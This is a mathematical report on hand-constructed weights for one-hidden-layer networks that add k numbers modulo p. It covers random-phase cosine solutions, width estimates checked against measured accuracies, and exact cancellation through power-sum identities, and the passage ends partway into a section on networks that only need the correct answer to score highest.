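# Closed-form neural networks for adding many numbers modulo p: weights, width and data

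## The k-operand task and the known network for two operands

Modular addition works like addition on a clock face. The numbers run from 0 to p−1 for some fixed whole number p, the modulus, and a sum that reaches p starts again from 0. With p = 5, for instance, the sum of 3 and 4 is 2. Machine-learning researchers use it as a small test case because the rule is simple to state, yet a network that starts from random weights has to find it from examples. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, wrote down by hand the weights of a network that adds two numbers. The weights are cosines, and school trigonometry is enough to check them. It is harder to work out how that solution changes when the network must add k numbers.

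### The task and the network

Each of the k numbers, or operands, enters the network as a one-hot vector, a list of p entries with a 1 in the position of the number and 0 everywhere else. With p = 5, the number 3 becomes (0, 0, 0, 1, 0). This encoding does not show that 3 comes after 2, or even that the symbols are numbers. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers on tables of such unrelated symbols. They pointed out that addition modulo p−1 and multiplication of non-zero numbers modulo a prime p are the same task for such a network, because renaming the symbols turns one table into the other.

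The network itself has one hidden layer of N neurons, and N is its width. A neuron holds one adjustable weight for every value that every operand can take. For a given input it picks out the weights that belong to the operands, adds them, and applies a fixed function, the activation, to the total. It then multiplies the result by p output weights, one for each possible answer. Adding these contributions over all neurons gives p scores, and the highest score is the network's answer. With two operands a and b and squaring as the activation, the score of a candidate answer c is

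score(c) = sum over neurons of w(c) · (u(a) + v(b))²

where u, v and w are the neuron's own weights, 3Np numbers in all. Some such nonlinear step is unavoidable. Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Group Composition*, prove that no linear map can turn the encoded operands into the encoded sum, once the encoding is centred on zero.

The first-layer weights are called embeddings and can be separate or shared. Separate embeddings give each operand's position its own weights, so u and v can differ. A shared embedding uses the same weights for every position, so the first layer receives only a count of how often each number occurs. *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (Huang and Li, 2025) uses a shared embedding and gives the number of distinct inputs as the binomial coefficient "k+p−1 choose p−1". For four operands modulo 47, that makes 230,300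 inputs, against 4,879,681 ordered lists (own calculation). Since a sum does not depend on order, sharing loses no information that the task needs, but it does have a drawback once the cosines are in place.

### Numbers on a circle

The numbers 0 to p−1 can be placed at equal steps around a circle, with a at the angle 2πa/p. Adding numbers modulo p then means adding angles, because a full turn doesn't change the position on the circle, just as adding p doesn't change a number modulo p. More generally, a can be placed at the angle 2πζa/p, where the whole number ζ is the frequency. The cosine of that angle completes ζ cycles as a runs through its p values. A phase φ shifts the curve along its cycle and gives cos(2πζa/p + φ). Frequencies ζ and p−ζ give the same family of curves, so an odd p has (p−1)/2 different non-zero frequencies. For p = 5, they are 1 and 2.

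The score of an answer c is cos(2πζ(a+b−c)/p). This cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when its angle is a whole number of turns, that is, when p divides ζ(a+b−c). If p is prime and the frequency ζ is not a multiple of p, then p must divide a+b−c, and the only such c between 0 and p−1 is the correct sum. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) and *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024) both build on this property. It fails for some non-zero frequencies when p is not prime. For example, with p = 6 and ζ = 2, an answer that is off by 3 scores as high as the correct one.

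So a single frequency is enough in principle. The trouble is the margin, meaning the score of the correct answer minus the highest score of a wrong one. With one frequency the margin is 1 − cos(2π/p), which is 0.69 for p = 5 but only 0.0015 for p = 113 (own calculation). Adding up the frequencies fixes this, because the waves all peak together at the right answer and disagree everywhere else. For p = 5, a = 3 and b = 4, direct calculation gives:

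| Candidate answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
| Frequency 2 | 0.31 | −0.81 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Sum | −0.5 | −0.5 | 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The same thing happens for every odd p. The sum over all (p−1)/2 frequencies equals (p−1)/2 at the correct answer and −1/2 at every other answer, so the margin is p/2, or 56.5 for p = 113. Using all the frequencies also removes the need for a prime modulus, since the others break any tie at one frequency, and Gromov allows any whole number p.

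### Gromov's weights

What remains is to get cos(2πζ(a+b−c)/p) out of a neuron that can only add u(a) to v(b) and square the total. Gromov's weights for one neuron, leaving out constant factors, are

u(a) = cos(2πζa/p + φ₁)

v(b) = cos(2πζb/p + φ₂)

w(c) = cos(2πζc/p + φ₁ + φ₂)

Every neuron has its own frequency and its own pair of random phases φ₁ and φ₂. The phase of its output weight must be φ₁ + φ₂ for the construction to work.

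To see why, write A and B for the two angles inside u(a) and v(b), and expand the square:

(cos A + cos B)² = cos²A + cos²B + 2 cos A cos B

The last part is the product term, the only one in which the two operands meet. The two squares each depend on one operand alone, so neither carries any information about the sum. The product term, by a standard identity, equals cos(A+B) + cos(A−B), and the first of these contains a+b. Multiplying everything by w(c) splits the expression further, into nine waves of frequency ζ:

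| The wave runs with | Height | Phase left over |
|---|---|---|
| **a + b − c** | **1/2** | **none** |
| a + b + c | 1/2 | 2φ₁ + 2φ₂ |
| a − b − c | 1/2 | −2φ₂ |
| a − b + c | 1/2 | 2φ₁ |
| 2a − c | 1/4 | φ₁ − φ₂ |
| 2a + c | 1/4 | 3φ₁ + φ₂ |
| 2b − c | 1/4 | φ₂ − φ₁ |
| 2b + c | 1/4 | φ₁ + 3φ₂ |
| c | 1 | φ₁ + φ₂ |

The first wave is the useful one, and it is the only one without a phase, because the phase of the output weight cancels the phases of the inputs. In the sum over many neurons, the useful waves therefore line up, while the other eight have random shifts and mostly cancel. If the neurons use all frequencies equally often, the spike in the previous table remains. Three of the eight unwanted waves come from the product term itself, so removing the two squares would not eliminate them all.

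A single neuron cannot compute the sum on its own. Take p = 5, frequency 1 and both phases zero. The input and output weights for the numbers 0 to 4 are then 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. For a = 3 and b = 4, the neuron adds −0.81 and 0.31, squares the total to get 0.25, and multiplies that by the output weights. The scores are 0.25, 0.08, −0.20, −0.20 and 0.08, so the answer 0 scores highest and the correct answer, 2, ties for lowest. Because a square is never negative, no input makes this neuron score another answer higher than the answer 0. The input changes only the size of the gap. Neurons with other phases give their highest scores to other answers, and the correct sum comes from combining the scores of all the neurons.

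At the correct answer, the useful waves of N neurons add up to N/2, while the sum of the unwanted waves varies around zero and is typically about √N in size (own calculation). With 100 neurons, the two sums are 50 and about 10; with 10,000 neurons, they are 5,000 and about 100. The solution is therefore approximate and improves with width. Once the network has more neurons than there are frequencies, additional neurons repeat existing frequencies with different phases. In Gromov's experiments, trained networks reached perfect accuracy at a smaller width than the formula did, presumably because training can tune the phases, which the formula sets at random. *Symmetry without a manifold* (2026) shows that carefully chosen phases can remove the unwanted waves completely with eight neurons per frequency.

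If the two operands share an embedding, they use the same weights, so φ₁ = φ₂. The waves in 2a−c and 2b−c in the table then lose their phases too and no longer cancel. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, prove that the network then has false peaks at 2a and 2b, each half as high as the true one whenever a and b differ. For 3 and 4 modulo 5, the false peaks are at 1 and 3. The correct answer still has the highest output, but its margin is half what it would be with separate embeddings.

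### Trained networks and grokking

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) analyzed a small transformer trained to add modulo 113. They found that it places the numbers on circles, at five main frequencies, and adds them by rotation. The network that He and colleagues trained, with 512 neurons, p = 23 and the ReLU activation (which replaces negative totals by zero), is much closer to the one above. They found that each neuron uses a single cosine frequency and that the network as a whole uses all 11.

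The task is well known largely because of the timing of this discovery. A network can answer all its training examples correctly but fail on test examples for a long time before its test accuracy suddenly rises, which Power and colleagues called grokking. Their most extreme case was division modulo 97 with half of the table as training data. Training accuracy was close to perfect within 1,000 steps, but accuracy on the other half took nearly a million steps to catch up. In the addition experiment of Nanda and colleagues, which used 30% of all pairs for training, test accuracy rose after around 10,000 passes through the data.

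Nanda and colleagues found that the cosine mechanism builds up gradually while test accuracy is still poor. Test accuracy jumps later, when weight decay, a constant pull of all weights towards zero, removes what the network had memorised. They saw no grokking without such a pull. However, Gromov got grokking from plain gradient descent with no regularisation, and Power and colleagues used no weight decay in their million-step run. The architectures and training methods differed, so these results don't directly contradict each other, but weight decay can't be a general requirement.

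### From two operands to k

A network that adds k numbers modulo p has pᵏ possible inputs. For p = 5, that is 25 inputs with two operands, 625 with four and almost ten million with ten. A researcher can train on a large share or all of the inputs when there are two operands, but not when there are ten and the modulus is of realistic size. The network then has to learn the rule from a tiny fraction of the cases.

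The neuron's activation also changes. The two-operand solution works because squaring a sum produces a product of two contributions. A sum of k angles needs a product of k contributions, one from each operand, which a square doesn't contain for k above two. The natural replacement is a power activation, which raises the neuron's total to the k-th power. Marchetti and colleagues split the result into the product term, which is k! times the product of all k contributions, and the remaining terms, which don't help with the task and have to cancel across neurons. Multiplying out the k-th power gives kᵏ products, of which k! contain every operand once. That share falls from half for two operands to 22% for three and under 4% for five (own calculation). Cosine weights still work, and *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) gives them for any k, but far more terms have to cancel.

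For the smallest modulus, p = 2, the operands are bits, and their sum modulo 2 is their parity, which is 0 if the number of ones is even and 1 if it is odd. The circle becomes two opposite points, and the only non-zero frequency maps the bits 0 and 1 to the signs +1 and −1. Adding bits modulo 2 then amounts to multiplying signs, which is how Morwani and colleagues write parity. Parity is a standard example in learning theory of a simple rule that is hard to learn, and Huang and Li describe modular addition as a generalisation of it.

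## Writing the weights for k operands with random phases

Gromov's weights for two operands extend to k operands with almost no change. Doshi, He, Das and Gromov give the general version in *Grokking Modular Polynomials*, and checking it requires only the trigonometry of the two-operand case. However, each additional operand multiplies the number of neurons required by roughly seven.

### The recipe

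Each neuron has a power activation, a single frequency ζ and a separate random phase for every operand, φ₁ to φₖ, each equally likely to fall anywhere on the circle. For operand number s and candidate answer c, its weights are

uₛ(a) = A · cos(2πζa/p + φₛ)

w(c) = A · cos(−2πζc/p − φ₁ − … − φₖ)

The phase of the output weight is therefore minus the sum of the input phases. Cosine is an even function, so for k = 2 this is the same output weight as before, written with the angle's sign reversed. The neurons cycle through the frequencies, so each occurs about equally often.

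The amplitude A follows from the condition

Aᵏ⁺¹ = 2ᵏ / (N · k!)

Every neuron's output contains k+1 factors of A, k from the power and one from the output weight, so the condition fixes the scale of the scores. With this choice, the correct answer scores close to 1 and every other answer close to 0, so the scores approximate the one-hot vector of the sum. The scale does not affect which answer scores highest. For two operands the factor is 2/N, as in the version of Gromov's formula in *To grok or not to grok* (2023).

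The recipe also covers sums in which every operand has a fixed multiplier, such as 2a₁ + 3a₂ + a₃. If operand s has the multiplier cₛ (the subscript sets it apart from the candidate answer c), its input weights become

uₛ(a) = A · cos(2πζcₛa/p + φₛ)

and the output weights stay as they are. This works because one-hot encoding gives each number a weight of its own, so the network can place the number a at the position of cₛa on the circle. The input weights of one neuron can then have different frequencies. With p = 23 and ζ = 4, an operand with the multiplier 3 gets a cosine of frequency 12. A multiplier of −1 gives subtraction. Gromov had already shown for two operands that any function of a single operand can take the place of a inside the cosine, which gives weights for a² + b², for example.

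The scheme also works for multiplication when p is prime. Every non-zero number modulo p is a power of a suitable base, so multiplying numbers means adding their exponents modulo p−1. Modulo 5, for example, the first four powers of 2 are 2, 4, 3 and 1, which covers every non-zero number. Since 3 is 2³ and 4 is 2², their product is 2⁵, which is 2 modulo 5. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* puts these exponents inside the cosines and adds separate weights for the number 0.

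### Expanding the cube

Three operands are enough to show the general pattern. Write θ₁, θ₂ and θ₃ for the angles inside the three input cosines, and leave out A. The cube of the total consists of

- the three cubes, such as cos³θ₁
- six terms of the form 3 cos²θ₁ cos θ₂
- the product term, 6 cos θ₁ cos θ₂ cos θ₃

A product of three cosines equals one quarter of the sum of four cosines. One is cos(θ₁+θ₂+θ₃), and each of the others has a minus sign in front of one angle. The wave that contains the sum of all three operands therefore has height 6/4. Multiplying by w(c) splits every wave into two waves of half the height, one containing −c and the other +c. The useful wave, which contains a₁+a₂+a₃−c, therefore has height 3/4. Its phase is zero because the output weight subtracts the φ₁+φ₂+φ₃ that comes from the inputs.

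For general k, the product term has the coefficient k!. Turning the product of k cosines into a sum of cosines halves the height k−1 times, and the output weight halves it once more. The useful wave therefore has height k!/2ᵏ, which is 1/2 for two operands, 3/4 for three and 3.75 for five.

For three operands, the full expansion has 44 waves (own calculation):

| Waves | Number | Height | Phase left over in the example |
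|---|---|---|---|
| **a₁ + a₂ + a₃ − c** | **1** | **3/4** | **none** |
| Others from the product term, e.g. a₁ + a₂ − a₃ − c | 7 | 3/4 | −2φ₃ |
| One operand, e.g. a₁ − c | 6 | 15/8 | −φ₂ − φ₃ |
| One operand doubled and another, e.g. 2a₁ + a₂ − c | 24 | 3/8 | φ₁ − φ₃ |
| One operand tripled, e.g. 3a₁ − c | 6 | 1/8 | 2φ₁ − φ₂ − φ₃ |

For any k, the phases cancel in no other wave. To cancel the phases of the output weight, a wave must contain each of the k input angles exactly once and with the same sign. The k-th power multiplies only k cosines together, so a wave with all k angles must come from the product term, which takes one factor from each operand. In every other wave, some whole-number combination of the phases remains. Because the phases are independent and uniform, this combination is also uniform on the circle, and the wave averages to zero over many neurons. *To grok or not to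 grok* calls this step the random phase approximation.

As with two operands, the useful waves outgrow the unwanted ones as the network gets wider, but the six unwanted waves that contain a single operand each start two and a half times as high as the useful one.

A shared embedding can do more harm here than with two operands, because the waves in 2a₁+a₂−c and 3a₁−c all lose their phases. For operands 0, 1 and 2, with p at least 7, the true peak at 3 has height 7/8 and the false peaks at 2 and 4 have height 6/8, so the correct answer still wins, but only narrowly (own calculation).

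### An estimate of the width

*Grokking Modular Polynomials* explains that the width grows with k because the number of unwanted terms rises exponentially, and a factor of 1/N has to suppress them. It doesn't say how many neurons this requires. This report estimates that number by comparing the noise from one neuron with its useful signal, but the estimate is not a proof.

At the correct answer, the useful signal of one neuron is k!/2ᵏ. The noise depends on the neuron's total S, the sum of k cosines with random angles. The neuron contributes Sᵏ times its output weight, and the square of a cosine averages 1/2, so the average squared contribution is about ½ · E[S²ᵏ], where E stands for the average over the random phases. Dividing by the squared signal gives

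Rₖ = ½ · E[S²ᵏ] · (2ᵏ/k!)²

The formula treats the output weight as independent of the inputs and counts the useful wave as part of the noise. Neither simplification changes the result much. For two operands the formula gives 4.5, while the exact values are 4.25 for the correct answer and 4 on average for a wrong one.

The remaining average comes from a classical problem. Imagine a walker who takes k steps of length 1, each in a random direction. S is the distance the walker has moved east, which can also be negative. *Random Walks in the Plane* tabulates the averages of powers of the straight-line distance from the start. For the power 2k, they are 6, 93, 2,716 and 127,905 for two to five steps. The eastward distance is the straight-line distance times the cosine of a random angle, so each entry has to be multiplied by the average of cos²ᵏ, which is the binomial coefficient "2k choose k"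 divided by 4ᵏ. For three operands:

E[S⁶] = 93 · 20/64 = 29.06

R₃ = ½ · 29.06 · (8/6)² = 25.8

As a check, the squares of the 44 heights in the table of waves also add up to 29.06. The same method gives an R₂ of 4.5, an R₄ of 165 and an R₅ of 1,119. For six operands, the average distance power is 8,848,236, so R₆ is 7,886.

With the normalising amplitude, the correct answer scores 1 on average, and the noise on each score has a standard deviation of √(Rₖ/N). With N = Rₖ neurons, the noise is therefore as large as the signal, which is far too much because the correct answer must outscore whichever of the p−1 wrong answers the noise raises most.

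A wrong answer wins if its noise exceeds that of the correct answer by more than 1. The difference between the two noises has a variance of about 2Rₖ/N. If it follows a bell curve, as sums over many independent neurons usually do, a given wrong answer wins with a probability below exp(−N/(4Rₖ)). The probability that any of the p−1 wrong answers wins is then below p · exp(−N/(4Rₖ)), and this bound drops below 1 once

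N > 4 · Rₖ · ln p

where ln is the natural logarithm. The factor 4 ln p is 12.5 for p = 23 and 18.9 for p = 113, so a modulus five times as large needs only one and a half times the width. This holds for a typical input. If the network must get all pᵏ inputs right at once, the same reasoning gives 4(k+1) ln p.

The number of operands matters far more than the modulus. As k goes from 2 to 6, each additional operand multiplies Rₖ by 5.7, 6.4, 6.8 and 7.0, and the factor approaches 8.4 for large k. This growth is only exponential, even though the number of terms grows as kᵏ, because the useful term also grows by a factor of k! and the ratio of the two is exponential. Marchetti and colleagues likewise report that networks with one hidden layer need exponentially many neurons in k.

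For two operands and the ReLU activation, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, turn this kind of argument into a proof. They use Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an average of independent, bounded quantities can stray from its expected value, and then add up the failure probabilities over all p answers. Their result is that the cosine weights fail on a given input with probability at most

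2p · exp(−NΔ²/72), with Δ = 4/(3π²) · (1 − cos(2π/p))

The factor p in front again makes the width grow with log p, but Δ makes the bound very loose. The proof allows any choice of non-zero frequencies, even the same one for every neuron, so it has to work with the tiny margin of a single frequency. For p = 23, the bound gives no guarantee until the network has about 11 million neurons (own calculation), far more than real networks need.

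### The test at p = 23

Doshi and colleagues put the formula into actual networks with p = 23 and measured how often the highest score was the correct one. They varied the number of operands from 2 to 6 and the width in powers of two from 8 to 131,072. Each accuracy comes from 10,000 randomly chosen inputs and is the best result out of 10 random seeds. A network that guesses gets 4.3% right. Every second width is shown here:

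| Width N | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 5 | k = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 25.5% | 5.5% | 4.5% | 4.3% | 4.7% |
| 32 | 84.5% | 19.4% | 6.2% | 4.6% | 4.9% |
| 128 | 100.0% | 66.5% | 15.3% | 5.9% | 4.4% |
| 512 | 100.0% | 99.9% | 44.2% | 10.4% | 5.8% |
| 2,048 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 94.6% | 32.6% | 9.2% |
| 8,192 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 78.8% | 21.3% |
| 32,768 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 55.2% |
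| 131,072 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 97.1% |

The smallest tested width to reach 100.0% was 128 for two operands, 1,024 for three, 4,096 for four and 65,536 for five. No tested width reached 100.0% for six operands.

These results allow a fairly sharp test of Rₖ. The next table gives the width at which half of the answers are correct, interpolated between neighbouring measurements, and compares it with the estimate (own calculation):

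| Operands | Rₖ | Width for 50% accuracy | That width divided by Rₖ | 4Rₖ ln p | Accuracy at the nearest tested width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.5 | 12 | 2.8 | 56 | 99.4% at 64 |
| 3 | 25.8 | 89 | 3.4 | 324 | 93.8% at 256 |
| 4 | 165 | 580 | 3.5 | 2,070 | 94.6% at 2,048 |
| 5 | 1,119 | 3,900 | 3.5 | 14,000 | 96.2% at 16,384 |
| 6 | 7,886 | 28,000 | 3.5 | 99,000 | 97.1% at 131,072 |

For three or more operands, the width for 50% accuracy stays at about 3.5 times Rₖ, even as the width itself grows more than 300-fold. The bell curve was the weakest assumption, because a single neuron with five operands can contribute up to 833 times the useful signal, but it seems to do little harm at these widths. The ratio for two operands is probably low because the reported result is the best of 10 seeds, which helps most when there are few neurons and results depend more on chance.

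The entries of 100.0% show that errors became rare, but not that the network adds every input correctly. Five operands modulo 23 have 6.4 million possible inputs, and the test covered less than 0.2% of them. Rounding to one decimal could also hide up to five errors in 10,000.

### How the solution fails

The useful wave is present at any width, but noise obscures it when the network is too narrow. The resulting errors don't tend to be close to the correct sum or favour particular answers. For five operands and 1,024 neurons, the estimated noise per score is 1.05, while the correct answer's average score is 1. One of the 22 wrong answers therefore usually gets the highest score, and measured accuracy is 18.7%. At 16,384 neurons, the estimated noise falls to 0.26 and measured accuracy rises to 96.2%. At 65,536 neurons, they are 0.13 and 100.0%.

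The noise is random only when the phases are chosen. After that the weights are fixed, and an input that the network gets wrong once it will always get wrong. A new draw of phases moves the errors to other inputs and can change their number. Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, measured this for two operands modulo 97 by drawing the phases 40 times at each width. With squaring neurons, the results were:

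| Width N | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation over the draws |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 61.5% | 5.1 points |
| 64 | 95.6% | 1.5 points |
| 96 | 99.65% | 0.2 points |
| 128 | 99.97% | 0.04 points |

So a lucky draw raises accuracy by several percentage points in a narrow network but barely changes it in a wide one. For this modulus, 4R₂ ln p is 82 neurons, which is where the accuracy levels off.

Swaroop also calculated a single ReLU neuron's contribution to the correct score when its weights follow the same cosine formula. The mean is 0.135 and the variance is 0.232, or 12.7 times the squared mean. For a squaring neuron this ratio is exactly 4.25, so ReLU should need about three times the width (own calculation). The measurements roughly agree, with 192 ReLU neurons reaching 92.2% and 64 squaring neurons reaching 95.6%.

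The phases do not have to be random, however. He et al. found that trained two-operand networks spread their phases evenly within each frequency, which cancels the noise at a finite width. *Why Do You Grok?* (2024) gives an exact two-operand solution that needs at most 4p neurons when p is odd, or at most 92 for p = 23.

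## Cancelling the unwanted terms exactly, and the number of neurons this takes

Exact cancellation is also possible for more than two operands, using an algebraic identity that turns a product into a sum of powers. In the smallest known construction, each additional operand multiplies the number of neurons by between two and three, compared with about seven for random phases.

### Writing a product as a sum of powers

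A single power neuron always produces the product term together with cross-terms, but a group of neurons can flip the signs of some inputs so that their cross-terms cancel. For two numbers this takes two squares:

4xy = (x+y)² − (x−y)²

For three numbers it takes four cubes:

24xyz = (x+y+z)³ + (x−y−z)³ + (−x+y−z)³ + (−x−y+z)³

With x = y = z = 1, the right-hand side is 27 − 1 − 1 − 1 = 24. Multiplying out the cubes gives these coefficients:

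| Term | (x+y+z)³ | (x−y−z)³ | (−x+y−z)³ | (−x−y+z)³ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x³ | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| x²y | 3 | −3 | 3 | −3 | 0 |
| **xyz** | **6** | **6** | **6** | **6** | **24** |

The remaining terms, such as y³ and yz², cancel in the same way.

Marchetti and colleagues prove the general version. It runs over all 2ᵏ ways of putting a plus or minus sign in front of each number:

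2ᵏ · k! · x₁x₂…xₖ = sum over all sign patterns of (product of the k signs) · (±x₁ ± x₂ … ± xₖ)ᵏ

It holds because the unwanted terms cancel in pairs. If x₁ occurs an even number of times, possibly zero, in a term of the expanded power, flipping the sign of x₁ leaves the term unchanged but reverses the product of the signs in front, so the two sign patterns cancel. The same is true of every other number, so a term can survive only if each number occurs in it an odd number of times, and therefore at least once. Since the power has only k factors, each number must occur exactly once, which leaves the product of all k numbers.

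Half of the patterns are redundant. Flipping all k signs multiplies both the power and the product of the signs by (−1)ᵏ, so opposite patterns contribute the same amount. One pattern from each pair is enough, so 2ᵏ⁻¹ neurons can multiply k numbers exactly.

This saving works only when the activation is a pure power. If the activation is z² + z, for example, the two-neuron version gives 4xy + 2y, and the other two sign patterns are needed to cancel the extra 2y. With all 2ᵏ patterns, the identity works for any polynomial activation of degree k.

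In the network, the numbers x₁ to xₖ are the cosine weights that the neuron selects. Flipping the sign of a cosine is the same as shifting it by half a turn, so the flipped neurons are still cosine neurons of the usual kind. The signs in front of the powers need no separate adjustment, because the output weight's phase is minus the sum of the input phases. Each half-turn shift of an input therefore shifts the output weight by half a turn and reverses its sign. The identity requires separate embeddings for the operands, because a neuron has to flip some operands and not others.

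### From products to the cosine of a sum

A group of 2ᵏ⁻¹ neurons can thus multiply its k inputs. We will call such a group a product unit. Product units eliminate the cross-terms, but not the unwanted waves that come from the product term itself, such as the one in a − b − c. Cancelling these waves requires combining several product units.

Li and colleagues use the school formulas for the sine and cosine of a sum. With C for the angle of the candidate answer, the formula for two operands is

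cos(A+B−C) = cos A cos B cos C − sin A sin B cos C + sin A cos B sin C + cos A sin B sin C

Each of the four terms is a product of two input factors, which a product unit can compute, and a factor that depends only on c, which serves as the output weight. A sine is a cosine shifted by a quarter turn, so all the weights are still cosines. With k operands, there are k+1 angles including C, and the expansion has 2ᵏ terms, one for each choice of sines and cosines with an even number of sines. Each term uses a product unit of 2ᵏ⁻¹ neurons, so each frequency uses 2²ᵏ⁻¹ neurons, which is 8 for two operands, 32 for three and 128 for four.

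The resulting network follows the random-phase recipe but takes its phases from a grid instead of drawing them at random. Each operand's phase is zero, a quarter, a half or three quarters of a turn, and the network contains all 4ᵏ combinations, half of which duplicate the other half (own calculation). Li and colleagues built this network to prove a result about the largest possible margin, and they note that their neuron count may not be the smallest.

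Marchetti and colleagues need fewer neurons because they give all operands in a product unit the same phase t. The output weight then has the phase −kt. For two operands, one unit computes

cos(A+t) · cos(B+t) · cos(C+2t)

Multiplying out such a product gives waves in which each input angle has a plus or minus sign and C can always be written with a minus sign. If r of the k input angles have a minus sign, the inputs contribute (k−r)t − rt to the wave's phase and the output weight contributes −kt. These add up to −2rt.

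The useful wave has r = 0, so its phase is zero whatever t is. For every other wave, r lies between 1 and k. The construction uses k+1 product units, with phases t = 0, π/(k+1), 2π/(k+1), …, kπ/(k+1). From one unit to the next, the phase of an unwanted wave moves by r/(k+1) of a full turn, which is never a whole number of turns because r is smaller than k+1. The wave's phases are therefore evenly spaced around the circle, and its k+1 copies add up to zero.

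With only k evenly spaced phases, the wave in which all input angles have a minus sign would shift by one full turn at each step, so it would not cancel. It would produce a false peak at minus the correct sum, as high as the true peak.

The method can be checked on the earlier example of 3 + 4 modulo 5 at frequency 1. Two operands need three product units, with t at 0°, 60° and 120°. Their contributions to the scores are as follows (own calculation):

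| Candidate answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| t = 0° | −0.25 | −0.08 | 0.20 | 0.20 | −0.08 |
| t = 60° | −0.05 | −0.10 | −0.01 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| t = 120° | −0.31 | 0.41 | 0.56 | −0.06 | −0.60 |
| Sum | −0.61 | 0.23 | 0.75 | 0.23 | −0.61 |

The three rows add up to exactly three quarters of the pure wave −0.81, 0.31, 1, 0.31, −0.81, though no single row has that shape. Each product unit consists of two squaring neurons, so this takes six neurons instead of the eight used by the expansion into sines and cosines.

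In general, the phase average takes (k+1) · 2ᵏ⁻¹ neurons per frequency. For p = 47, which has 23 frequencies, the totals are:

| Operands | Expansion into 2ᵏ products | Average over k+1 phases | Random phases (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 184 | 138 | 69 |
| 3 | 736 | 368 | 400 |
| 4 | 2,944 | 920 | 2,500 |
| 5 | 11,776 | 2,208 | 17,000 |

The last column is the earlier estimate, 4Rₖ ln p. The size of the expansion quadruples with each added operand, and it is below this estimate only for five or more operands.

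Both exact constructions cover all frequencies, so their neuron counts grow in proportion to p, whereas the random-phase estimate grows only with log p. For three operands modulo 113, the phase average takes 896 neurons and the random-phase estimate is about 490 (own calculation). With many operands and a moderate modulus, however, the exact solution is far smaller. For five operands modulo 23, the phase average takes 1,056 neurons, while random phases needed 65,536 in the earlier test. For six operands modulo 23, the phase average takes 2,464 neurons and is correct on all 148 million possible inputs.

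### How many neurons are necessary

The neuron counts given so far are sufficient. Proving that no smaller network would work is harder, and the existing proofs cover only part of the problem.

Carlini, Catalisano and Geramita (2011), in *The Solution to Waring's Problem for Monomials*, determined the smallest number of powers that add up to any given product of variables. For k different variables, each occurring once, that number is 2ᵏ⁻¹, so no choice of weights, even complex ones, can shorten the identity above.

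Their proof uses algebraic geometry, but a simpler argument gives a somewhat weaker bound. Suppose that N fourth powers add up to wxyz. Differentiating with respect to w and x turns wxyz into yz and each fourth power into a multiple of a square, so yz is a combination of N squares. Other pairs of variables give the other products, so combinations of the same N squares must produce all six of wx, wy, wz, xy, xz and yz. These products are linearly independent, so this argument shows that N must be at least 6, while the true minimum is 8.

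For k variables, this argument gives a lower bound equal to the number of ways to choose half of them, rounded down if k is odd. *The power of deeper networks for expressing natural functions* (Rolnick and Tegmark, 2017) proves this bound for networks with one hidden layer that multiply their inputs. For ten inputs the bound is 252, while pure powers need 512. But the bound also applies to networks that only approximate the product, provided they can do so to any desired accuracy. Allowing a small error therefore doesn't avoid the exponential growth.

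Rolnick and Tegmark also find that activations whose Taylor series contains every power up to 2k need a minimum of exactly 2ᵏ neurons, twice the number for a pure power. This fits the z² + z example, in which the lower-order terms made the second half of the sign patterns necessary. With more layers, the number of neurons needs to grow only linearly in k.

But modular addition does not ask for a product of arbitrary numbers. It asks for the cosine of a sum, and the network only has to produce it at the p points that the operands can take. Carlini, Catalisano and Geramita (2011), in *The Waring rank of the sum of pairwise coprime monomials*, provide a result that comes closer to this. They prove that if several products have no variables in common, the minimum numbers of powers simply add up. In complex notation, the cosine of a sum is half of

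e^(iθ₁) · … · e^(iθₖ) + e^(−iθ₁) · … · e^(−iθₖ)

If we treat the 2k exponentials as separate variables, these are two products of k variables each, and their sum needs 2 · 2ᵏ⁻¹ = 2ᵏ powers. The minimum for one frequency would then be 4 neurons for two operands and 16 for four, while the phase average uses 6 and 40.

However, the exponentials are not really separate variables, because e^(iθ) times e^(−iθ) is always 1. In terms of sines and cosines, this is the rule that cos² + sin² = 1, and a network can exploit it. For two operands,

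(cos A + cos B)² + (sin A − sin B)² = 2 + 2 cos(A+B)

This gives the cosine of the sum from two squares instead of four, but adds a constant (own calculation). Averaging over three phases removes the constant and brings the total back to six neurons, so the trick saves no neurons. It does show that a lower bound for free variables need not hold for the actual inputs.

Marchetti and colleagues are inconsistent about whether a width of (k+1) · 2ᵏ⁻¹ neurons per frequency is sufficient or necessary. They derive it as a sufficient width in the main text, but call it a "theoretical lower bound for perfect learning" in the caption of the figure on their training runs. Their proof supports only sufficiency. Relying on Carlini and colleagues, they show that building a product unit requires a width of order 2ᵏ, but they don't prove that an exact network has to consist of separate product units, or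 that it needs k+1 of them per frequency.

They do prove that when enough neurons share a frequency to reach the lowest possible error, any solution with that error must make their cross-terms cancel when summed over the whole group. This leaves open whether a smaller group could do the same.

For a power activation, the known exact solutions need a number of neurons exponential in k, and so do the product units they are built from. Proving that every one-hidden-layer network for modular addition needs exponential width would require a further step.

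### When only the highest score matters

Both exact constructions use all the frequencies. A one-hot vector contains all frequencies equally, so a network that leaves one out cannot reproduce the vector exactly. But a network can leave most of them out if it only has to give the correct answer the highest score.

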